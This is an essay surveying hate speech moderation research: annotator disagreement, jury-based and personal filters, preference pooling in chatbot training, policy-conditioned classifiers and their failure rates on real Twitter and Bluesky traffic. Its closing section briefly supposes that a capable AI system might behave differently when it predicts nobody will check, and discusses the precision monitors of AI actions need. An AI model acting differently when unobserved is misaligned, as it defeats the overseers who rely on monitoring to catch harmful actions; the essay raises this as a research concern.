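| Real classifier, ROC AUC | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Real classifier, precision | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Real classifier, recall | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The real classifier is already about as good as the perfect majority predictor, so better technology could hardly raise its corrected score as long as it must give everyone the same answer. The fall in recall means that when an individual finds a comment toxic, the classifier labels it toxic only about half the time. Correction lowers scores much less on tasks with clearer answers. The perfect majority predictor still had a corrected accuracy of 99.7% at identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses.

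The same data helps to answer the objection that disagreement is mostly error. If every label counts as a sincere opinion, the perfect majority predictor scores 0.70. Removing the slips raises this to 0.73, which closes only about an eighth of the gap to a perfect score. A second way of estimating slips, from patterns across annotators, closes about a third of the gap, so most of the disagreement is stable under either estimate.

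But a stable opinion can still be mistaken. Someone who misreads African American English will probably misread it the same way next week, so the correction will count their label as a sincere opinion. Asking people twice can catch carelessness, but detecting a consistent misunderstanding requires something like the experiment in which Sap and colleagues told annotators about the dialect.

### Choosing a jury

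If a platform can't agree with everyone, it can at least choose openly whose judgement to follow. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system for this from 107,620 comments with five ratings each. The 17,280 annotators had also given details such as their gender, race, age and politics. The system works as follows:

1. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment that none of them has seen. It combines a language model, which reads the comment, with a network like those that recommend films.
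2. The operator decides who should fill the seats on a jury, usually of 12. For example, half could go to women, or four to Black jurors.
3. The system randomly picks annotators who fit those seats, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this for 100 different juries.
4. The verdict is the median of the 100 averages. The system also reports how many juries would have decided differently.

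Suppose there are only five juries, and their averages for the mosque comment are 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 2.4. The median is 1.1, so the comment counts as toxic if the threshold is 1, but the operator can see that two of the five juries would have cleared it. As with Tournesol's median, the unusually strict jury has no extra influence on the result.

The operator can also ask for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict, or reserve some seats for people with relevant experience. For example, a comment about a mosque could automatically get more Muslim jurors, if the data includes religion.

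To test the system, Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. The share of non-white jurors in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that among the original annotators. On average, the juries' decisions differed from an ordinary classifier's on 13.6% of comments. These were mostly hard cases, on which two random annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other comments.

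Some of the 13.6% of decisions that changed would probably have changed even if the moderators had kept the original mix of jurors, because the jury model predicted the average rating of existing groups of ten annotators better than the ordinary classifier did, with a typical error of 0.27 points instead of 0.41. The study doesn't show that the new decisions were better, because it didn't test them in a real community.

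Filling seats by race or gender can also stereotype people, by treating one Black woman's opinion as the opinion of all Black women. Gordon and colleagues tried to avoid this by modelling individuals, which also made predictions more accurate. An ordinary classifier was off by 0.90 points on average when predicting one person's rating. Adding information about the person's groups reduced the error to 0.81, and also learning from their past ratings reduced it to 0.61. Group membership alone provided less than a third of the total improvement.

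The operator still chooses jurors by group, and the final verdict does not show the differences within each group. Sap and colleagues' findings suggest that choosing jurors by belief might change more decisions, but a platform that did this would appear to be choosing the verdict.

An operator can also pick a bad jury, by accident or on purpose. If it chooses racist jurors, the classifier will be racist too. Gordon and colleagues warn that a platform might use the jury to avoid blame for its own decision, and recommend that it publish the jury's composition and let outsiders try others. These steps would help people challenge the choice of jurors, but the annotators who serve as jurors never discuss a case or learn how the system used their predicted votes.

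*Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) tested another way to predict individual ratings, by giving language models an annotator's demographics, survey answers and past ratings. This makes it easier to model people, but it requires a platform to hold sensitive information about them.

### Letting each person set the threshold

A platform could avoid choosing a jury by letting each user decide for themselves. It would then hide the mosque comment from the four people who object to it and show it to the other six.

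Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026), in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, built a filter that learns a separate threshold for each user on ten measures, including insult, dehumanisation and violence. New users start at the population's median. If someone flags a post that was below their threshold on one of the measures, the filter becomes stricter:

new threshold = (1 − α) × old threshold + α × severity of the post

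The value of α starts near 0.3 and falls to 0.1 after 100 ratings, so early feedback counts more. If the threshold is 0.6 and the user flags a post with a severity of 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.51 when α is 0.3, but only to 0.57 when α is 0.1. The threshold rises again if the user accepts posts with a severity well above it.

Several copies of a language model then judge each post. One picks up to three "experts", such as a linguist or a psychologist, and tells them about the user's thresholds. If the experts disagree, another copy imitates the user, and a final one decides.

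Gajewska and colleagues tested this on 1,702 judgements by 100 annotators. They used macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to hateful and neutral posts. The personal filter scored 81.5%, compared with 61.8% for one filter applied to everyone. This gain of about 20 percentage points is the "32% improvement" in the paper's abstract, which is a relative figure. A single copy of the model with the same user profiles scored 74.5%, so most of the gain came from personalisation rather than the panel of experts.

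The shared filter was also a weak baseline. BERTweet, an ordinary classifier trained on tweets, has a published score of 80.5% on the same collection, although that score comes from a different test and isn't directly comparable. The personal filter caught 750 of the 752 posts that users considered hateful, but it also hid 311 of the 950 they considered neutral, about a third, which many people would not accept.

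People who receive a lot of abuse want more control, but they also want to see what a filter has done. In *Take the Power Back*, Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 activists in Germany three times about personal filters for Instagram. All had experienced hate speech online. All 40 rated filters as important for comments, and 35 did for the home feed. For comments, Reels and direct messages, the most popular feature was choosing what happens to detected hate speech, such as blurring it or moving it to a folder for later. Being able to reverse the filter's decisions also ranked highly for comments.

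For the home feed, the activists' first priority was a filter that could distinguish hate speech from posts arguing against it. They preferred word filters where they could predict the abuse, such as in comments, and more automation in feeds, where they couldn't. The tool was imaginary, and the researchers had told participants not to worry about what was technically possible. Even so, some participants thought separate settings for particular posts or accounts would be too much work.

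A personal filter also doesn't protect its user from people who still see the post. If a post falsely accuses someone of a crime or reveals their address, hiding it from them doesn't stop a stranger from coming to their home. In the mosque example, the comment would still reach everyone inclined to agree with it, but the people most likely to answer or report it would no longer see it.

Gajewska and colleagues recognise that personal filters can shift the work of staying safe onto the people under attack. They propose that platforms enforce a minimum standard for everyone and let users subscribe to filters made by trusted organisations. This would reduce the work for users, but the platform would still have to decide which posts fall below the minimum. A jury would be more useful for that decision than a personal threshold. Personal filters make most sense for posts that some people find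 upsetting but that do little harm to anyone who doesn't read them.

### Pooled preferences in chatbots

Companies face a similar choice when they train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the company trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) compares this with content moderation, because in both cases a company turns contested judgements into one standard for a huge number of people.

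Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt answer to a question and 40% prefer a cautious one. The Bradley-Terry model, which Tournesol also builds on, gives the blunt answer a reward 0.41 points higher. A chatbot trained only to maximise this reward would give everyone the blunt answer. As with a majority vote on a comment, the result would be the same whether the 40% slightly preferred caution or had a serious reason for it.

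Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. Of those who wanted truthfulness, some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. People also disagreed about how human a chatbot should seem and whether it should have guardrails. Many distinguished between what it should do by default and on request, a distinction that a choice between two answers can't record.

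These figures probably understate how much people agree, because the participants wrote only a few sentences, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. Two researchers independently coded a sample of the answers for the values expressed. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Personalisation is easier to defend for a chatbot than for a public feed, because one user can usually get blunt answers and another cautious ones without affecting anyone else. But when an answer could harm a third person, the user's preference isn't enough to decide what the chatbot should say, just as a reader's threshold for hate speech isn't enough to decide what should happen to a post about someone else.

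## Testing hate speech detectors against written policies and real traffic

Juries and personal filters rely on how people react to a post. A platform can instead write down what it forbids and test whether a classifier's decisions match those rules. Annotators then only have to decide whether a post breaks a particular rule, and people who dislike the outcome can argue about the rule itself.

### Forty-one rules

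In November 2022, Facebook's hate speech policy had 41 guidelines in four tiers of severity. *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides a set of test sentences for each guideline. Graduate students searched existing collections for sentences that violated the guidelines. For some guidelines they found very few, such as only three sentences that offered to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity, so they added sentences they wrote or generated with GPT-3. Other students checked every sentence and removed any that even one of them voted against.

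The team also collected acceptable sentences that closely resembled the hateful ones, because a detector that flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The final set had 7,704 examples. Even with written guidelines, the students still disagreed about whether hateful sentences matched them. Their agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Zheng and colleagues tested Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and two open models, one from Facebook and one from the research group Cardiff NLP. The table gives the average results for all four.

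| Guidelines | Hateful sentences missed | Acceptable sentences flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tier 1, such as dehumanising or violent speech | 34% | 47% |
| Tier 2, such as expressions of contempt | 34% | 52% |
| Tier 3, such as calls for exclusion | 59% | 38% |
| Tier 4, such as offers to change someone's sexual orientation | 52% | 36% |

OpenAI's service had the lowest average failure rate, at 29%. Most of the detectors missed "MAKE WOMEN PROPERTY AGAIN!!!!", which contains no slur or swear word. Changing the thresholds reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Raising Perspective's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cut its false alarms on Tier 1 from 65% to 43% but increased its misses from 35% to 62%.

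The detectors had learned other definitions of hate speech, so some of these failures come from differing definitions rather than a lack of ability. Adding half of HateModerate to the training data of a Cardiff NLP model cut its failure rate on the other half from 42% to 28%. But on a small separate test, the retrained model wrongly flagged 67% of sentences with reclaimed slurs about women, up from 47%.

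These scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the effort of retraining still matters. Collecting and checking the examples took seven months, and a platform would have to repeat part of that work whenever it changed a rule.

### The rules change

Meta announced changes to its rules in January 2025 in *More speech and fewer mistakes*. It lifted restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender, and its revised policy no longer explicitly banned describing women as household objects or property. A detector that had learned to catch the sentence about women as property would have been enforcing a deleted clause, although another clause might still have covered it.

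Test sets become outdated in the same way. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) used HateModerate in October 2026 with Meta's 2022 guidelines. Meta had since replaced those guidelines, so a perfect score would have shown that a model could follow the old rules.

Policies also differ between platforms. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's moderation policy, 9,412 in X's and 26,298 in Meta's. A classifier with one fixed definition of hate speech can't fit all of them. Perspective, the best-known classifier of this kind, is being retired. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) links its retirement to a wider move towards language models that can take a written policy as input.

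### Giving the model the policy

A traditional classifier never sees the policy and has to infer it from annotators' labels. In October 2025 OpenAI released two open models that take the policy as an input instead, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. They work as follows:

1. **Policy:** the operator writes instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rules, and examples close to the boundary.
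2. **Post:** the operator adds the text to be judged.
3. **Reasoning:** the model writes out how the definitions and criteria apply to the post.
4. **Verdict:** the model gives its decision in the requested format, which can include the number of the broken rule and a short reason.

In a sample verdict from OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model flags a post under rule H2.f because it "compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing". OpenAI trained an earlier internal version by rewarding it for reaching the same verdicts as human experts.

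The guide suggests that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, or a few hundred words. Meta's policy is dozens of times longer, so a platform like Facebook would have to split or compress it, and whoever did so would decide which exceptions to leave out.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the models received several policies at once and had to judge each input correctly under all of them. The larger open model succeeded on 46.3% of inputs, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from and 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. The models are also too slow and costly to run on everything, so OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which content its internal version checks.

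Mazzoni and Failla's more recent test used two models that read a policy and return a choice or a probability without writing out any reasoning. Given all 41 Facebook guidelines, the better model, Jev, flagged 98.2% of the hateful sentences, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about two-thirds of the acceptable ones. It chose the correct guideline, or correctly answered "no rules broken", for only 29.4% of all sentences. The other model, Laya, flagged nearly everything.

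Reddit's community rules were also hard to apply. In a test with equal numbers of acceptable and rule-breaking comments, GPT-5.2 gave the exact right answer at most 57.7% of the time. A model that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50%.

### Changing one clause

A high score on a fixed test doesn't prove that a model is following the policy, because it may have learned during training what people usually call hateful. Changing the policy can separate the two. Suppose a platform bans comparing people to vermin because of their religion, ethnicity or politics, and then deletes "or politics":

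| Post | Verdict before | Verdict after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Greens are vermin" | Remove | Leave up |
| The same remark about a religious group | Remove | Remove |
| A complaint about vermin in a kitchen | Leave up | Leave up |

A model that relies on memorized labels will give the same three answers under both policies, so it must get one wrong. A model that responds only to the new policy's greater leniency might also leave up the remark about the religious group. Apart from lucky guesses, only a model that applies the clause itself should get all six verdicts right.

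The moderation company Zentropi trained a model called CoPE on contradictory examples, so that the right label depends on the policy and memorising labels doesn't help (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025, *CoPE*). Across seven kinds of harm, including hate speech, the model was at least as accurate as the leading models of the time, at about 1% of their size.

Other evidence suggests that models can keep their original verdicts even when given a policy that conflicts with them, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) asked two small, older models to judge 500 tweets without a policy. They then gave the models either a looser policy, which removed only explicit dehumanisation, or a stricter one, which removed all slurs and offensive language. The models changed between 48% and 73% of the verdicts the researchers counted as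 conflicting with the new policy.

However, the researchers seem to have counted a tweet as conflicting with the stricter policy whenever a model had allowed it. Llama, one of the models, had allowed 127 tweets. Judging by the published percentages, annotators had labelled 99 of these neither hateful nor offensive, so a model following the policy should have left those up. With the stricter policy in its prompt, Llama changed 61 of the 127 verdicts, so it removed at least 33 of those 99 tweets.

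After fine-tuning on the stricter policy, Llama changed 27 verdicts, 22 of them among the 28 hateful or offensive tweets and only 5 among the 99 harmless ones. Barreto and colleagues concluded from the small total that the model had become more resistant, but by this breakdown it had become more obedient. A test of obedience needs to include both posts whose verdicts should change and posts whose verdicts should not.

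Verdicts should also stay the same when someone rewords a policy without changing its meaning. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that small changes in wording can alter decisions on the same content. The format of the answer can also matter. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), researchers swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On one benchmark, which was not about hate speech, the small model Gemma-2-9B went from 26% false alarms and 6% misses to 4% false alarms and 46% misses.

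Mazzoni and Failla found more reason to doubt that models rely on the written rules. They showed Jev five similar sentences with their correct labels, but replaced the guideline names with meaningless codes and left out the policy. Its share of exact answers rose from 29.4% to 52.5%. With both the examples and the full policy, it scored 51.6%. The examples helped this model much more than the rules did, so a platform that edited a clause would probably have to relabel its examples too.

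A model's written reasoning doesn't prove that it followed the policy either. OpenAI cautions that its models' reasoning can include invented content and may not reflect the policy they were given. An operator can check a verdict by deleting the rule the model cited and running the model again. If no other rule covers the post, the verdict should change.

### One day on Twitter

HateModerate contains more hateful sentences than acceptable ones, whereas hateful posts are rare on a real platform. In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this difference matters, using tweets from a single day, 21 September 2022. They randomly sampled 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages, including Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish, and 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three trained annotators labelled every tweet.

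On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, with rates ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The researchers then compared publicly available detectors by average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks hateful posts above the rest by averaging its precision as the threshold is lowered to catch more of them. Average precision was 87.2% on a set of artificial test sentences and 40% on academic collections, but only 9.4% on the real tweets.

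Much of the difference came from posts that were rude but not hateful. These were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hate speech and made up about a third of the tweets that the detectors scored highest. The detectors also flagged posts that quoted hate speech to criticise it. Academic datasets contain little hatred based on politics, such as "Greens are vermin", which accounted for up to two-thirds of the hate speech in the German sample.

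Even a very good detector has trouble when hate speech is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The table compares a balanced test with a feed in which one post in 1,000 is hateful.

| | Balanced test | Real feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful posts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Other posts | 1,000 | 99,900 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Other posts flagged | 10 | 999 |
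| **Share of flagged posts that are hateful** | **98.9%** | **8.3%** |

If the platform automatically removed every flagged post, it would delete 11 acceptable posts for each hateful one. For half of the flagged posts to be hateful, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%. But the detector would be very useful to human reviewers, who would find one hateful post in every 12 they checked instead of one in every 1,000.

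### Whether newer models have closed the gap

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of the same day, tested a newer model, GPT-5.1. Annotators labelled 540,000 tweets according to Twitter's policy at the time. The average share of hateful tweets was only 0.29%, probably in part because the policy did not protect people for their political views. GPT-5.1 caught most of the hateful tweets, but only by wrongly flagging a very large number of others.

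Older classifiers did well at choosing tweets for human review, placing about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2% of their rankings. In a simulation, as many moderators as X had reported employing could have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets by checking the highest-scoring tweets first. Preventing 80% of that engagement in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. In reality, 80% of hateful tweets were still online five months later. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is how much platforms spend on moderation, although their simulation assumes that moderators review tweets soon after they are posted.

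Majumdar and colleagues got better results on Bluesky, using newer models and the platform's full policy. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, 55% of those Gemini 3.5 flagged were unsafe (precision), and it flagged 67% of the unsafe ones (recall). Bluesky's own system had no false positives but flagged only 12% of the unsafe posts. Gemini did better on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, with 88% precision and 97% recall, so the gap between tests and real traffic remained.

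That result is encouraging, but the random sample contained only 27 unsafe posts, and these included pornography and other harms besides hate speech. Neither study tested the strongest models available in late 2026, so the gap for hate speech may now be smaller.

Companies' own statistics can make detection look more complete than it is. Zheng and colleagues cite a Facebook report that its systems detected 95% of unwanted content before users saw it. Leaked documents cited in the 2026 Twitter study suggest that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021. Both figures could be accurate if the first covers only posts that Facebook eventually acted on.

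### Finding out what went wrong

A hateful post may stay up because the policy allows it, because the model misapplied the policy, or because the user evaded the model. Platforms need to know which of these happened, because improving the model won't help if the policy is at fault.

When a model misses a post that may be hate speech, engineers can start by asking the policy writers whether the post breaks a rule. If it doesn't but the policy writers wish it did, they should change the policy. If it does, engineers can rewrite the post in plain language, for example by changing "v3rmin" to "vermin", and test it again. If the model catches the plain version, the person who wrote the post probably evaded detection. If the model still misses it, the model is applying the policy incorrectly.

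The same approach works for posts that a platform wrongly removes. Suppose a policy bans slurs regardless of intent, and a gay man uses a reclaimed slur to describe himself. A model that removes his post applies the policy correctly, so the mistake is in the policy.

Some apparent misreadings come from gaps in the policy. Majumdar and colleagues gave two models the same Bluesky rules and found that the models tended to cite different rules when their verdicts differed. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision, and their agreement was 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. If people who have studied the policy can't agree on the right verdict, training a model to follow the text more closely won't help much.

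Evasion is harder to measure with a fixed set of examples, because nobody wrote those examples to get past the model being tested. On a live platform, people can see which posts disappear, then change their spelling or use a code word. A realistic test would let people keep rewriting posts until some got through, then count how many attempts it took.

### From moderating posts to controlling more capable systems

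OpenAI also trains its main reasoning models directly on its written safety rules and teaches them to reason about how the rules apply, a method it calls deliberative alignment. If a model could follow many unfamiliar policies and adjust correctly whenever a clause changed, that would be good evidence that a written specification can override behavior learned in earlier training. Designers could then correct some bad objectives by editing the specification instead of collecting thousands of new labels.

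Success at moderation would be weaker evidence that a system acting on its own for days follows its rules. A person can check a decision about a short post in seconds, but may be unable to tell whether a long piece of work followed every rule. A capable system might also behave differently when it predicts that nobody will check. Reliable enforcement doesn't make a policy good, since a model that can enforce a ban on hate speech could enforce a ban on criticising the government equally well.

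However, the same calculation for rare events applies to monitoring AI systems. If one in 1,000 of an AI system's actions were harmful, a monitor as accurate as the hate speech detector in the example would raise 11 false alarms for every harmful action it caught. The system's operator would need a much more precise monitor or enough people to investigate the alarms.
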